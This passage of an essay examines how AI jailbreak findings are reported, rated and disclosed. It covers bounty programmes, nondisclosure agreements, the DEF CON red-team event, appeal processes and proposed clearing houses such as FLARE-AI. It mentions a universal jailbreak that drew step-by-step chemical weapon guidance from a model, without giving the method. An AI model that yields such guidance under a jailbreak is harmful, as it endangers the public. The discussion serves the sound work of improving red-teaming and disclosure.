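Governments rarely overrule a developer in this way, so the developer's rating is usually the only one that counts. In their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this is unfair to finders and hides risks from the public.

Finders often can't tell how a developer will judge their work. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but neither shows participants the rubrics it uses to grade their reports. A jailbreak that gets the top rating at one company may attract little interest at another.

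A low rating also benefits the developer, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Developers may have a legal motive too, since a written record of a serious flaw could help someone who later sues for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives developers a reason to leave reports unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits was the cause, since an understaffed team might have responded the same way.

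Researchers who join either weapons programme must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without the company's consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. If a tester under such an agreement finds that the library chatbot's flaw also affects a bookshop that uses another company's model, it is unclear whether she can legally warn the bookshop's supplier.

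Both writers have a stake in these disputes, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper has found several jailbreaks himself. This is a reason to treat their view of developers' motives with some caution, but not their account of the agreements' terms, which they quote.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers have a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret temporarily, because criminals could use it before anyone blocks it. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify, though there is a case for it when the jailbreak produces information about weapons, because it may keep working on other companies' models and the answers it produced are still dangerous after the fix.

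Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept part of this argument and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed, and would also let them tell governments and other affected developers about it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the public should learn that a severe jailbreak existed and how long the developer took to block it.

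Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Google has a point, since a bounty programme works best for flaws that one team can fix, and attackers can keep rewording a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's classifier was ready in under three weeks, which supports their claim at least for a single technique.

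The developer needs to know about a flaw even if a full fix takes years. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools, they could complain about a single reply but found no way to describe a jailbreak method. The feedback button did not confirm that anyone had received the report.

Anthropic has shown that looser terms are possible. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a nondisclosure agreement, although the programme doesn't pay. Finders can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and are free to tell other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than weapons jailbreaks because of the pressure it faced after the June order. The subject matter probably also explains some of the difference, since many defenders can use the details of a cyber jailbreak, but very few people have a legitimate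 use for details about nerve agents.

### A public trial at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (2024) documents an attempt to handle reports of AI flaws more openly. On 9 August 2024, the organisers of Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference, told an audience that the hackers would fail to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The 495 hackers who took part could win cash by showing that the model's public documentation needed to describe its purpose, abilities or hazards more clearly.

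Under this acceptance rule, a judge can compare the model's behaviour with a written claim, which is easier than deciding how bad the behaviour is. But the result depends on how much the developer claims. If the library's documentation promises that the chatbot never discusses loans, leaking one borrower's name disproves the claim. The same leak might win nothing if the documentation warns that the chatbot may occasionally reveal personal information, even though the harm to the borrower is the same.

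The judges came from OLMo's own safety programme, so the event was a better test of open rules than of independent judgment. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge came closer to independent judging, because experts from the UK AI Security Institute ruled on appeals. But those experts were deciding whether an attack met written criteria, and independent experts might find it much harder to agree on how much harm a successful attack could do.

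### Published rubrics and appeals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert to tell whether a jailbreak counts as severe. The draft scales from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum are a start for cybersecurity. With a shared rubric, the two sides might still have disagreed about Fable 5, but they would have focused on whether the technique gave attackers anything new, and could have designed a test for that. Instead, one source told Axios that the solution might be for Anthropic to change its attitude.

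A detailed rubric for biological weapons could reveal which parts of an answer matter most to an attacker. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing the severity levels and showing the technical criteria only to vetted experts.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also let finders appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. A developer that regularly rated findings too low would then risk its reputation.

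Statistics from appeals alone could be misleading, though, because finders, such as competitors in Gray Swan's contests, have no reason to appeal against mistakes in their favour. The expert should therefore also re-rate a random sample of reports. Suppose the expert changes 12 ratings in that sample and raises all of them. If the developer's mistakes were equally likely in either direction, the chance of this would be 0.5^12, or about 1 in 4,000. The developer could still object that the expert is simply stricter, so having a second expert rate the same sample would help.

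Appeals also take time. No outside expert could have read Amazon's report, repeated the attack and tried it on harder targets within the 90 minutes that Anthropic says it had. The signatories of Stamos's letter asked for enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026). But if a jailbreak did unlock Mythos-level hacking, attackers could use it during a long appeal.

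A sensible compromise would be to restrict the affected function while the expert works. Anthropic could have sent all software security requests to an older model for a few days. Defenders would have lost some help, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

### A clearing house and FLARE-AI

As a longer-term measure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearing house would rate it against a standard rubric with help from outside specialists. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, the researcher could publish an account and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

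In June, this would at least have given Anthropic and the government the same report and an independent rating to argue about. It would also let a finder warn several developers without negotiating with each one. Existing arrangements cover only part of this. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information, but independent researchers need a way to submit their findings. The White House has launched a vulnerability clearing house, but Moussouris says it coordinates repairs to open-source software and critical infrastructure.

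A clearing house for jailbreaks would have less power over developers than its counterparts in software security have over vendors. A software vendor that ignores a report knows that the details may become public when the embargo ends. Nobody responsible would publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, so the clearing house could announce only that a severe flaw existed, which a stubborn developer might tolerate. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal. If developers funded it, their contributions should be fixed in advance so that they could not cut its budget in response to a harsh rating.

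FLARE-AI is the closest thing to a working version. Researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released the open-source tool in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process for software vulnerabilities. The project's paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), cites the coordinated disclosure framework that the DEF CON organisers had tested two years earlier.

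Using CERT/CC avoids building a new organisation, and its staff have long experience of getting rival companies to fix a shared flaw. But they would still need specialists to judge whether a model's reply could help someone build a weapon, and developers would have to cooperate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage in August and gave no figures for its use. The number of reports submitted would be a poor measure of success, since anyone can fill in a form. Better measures would be how many reports a developer acknowledged, how many led to a fix, and how often CERT/CC and the developer disagreed about severity.
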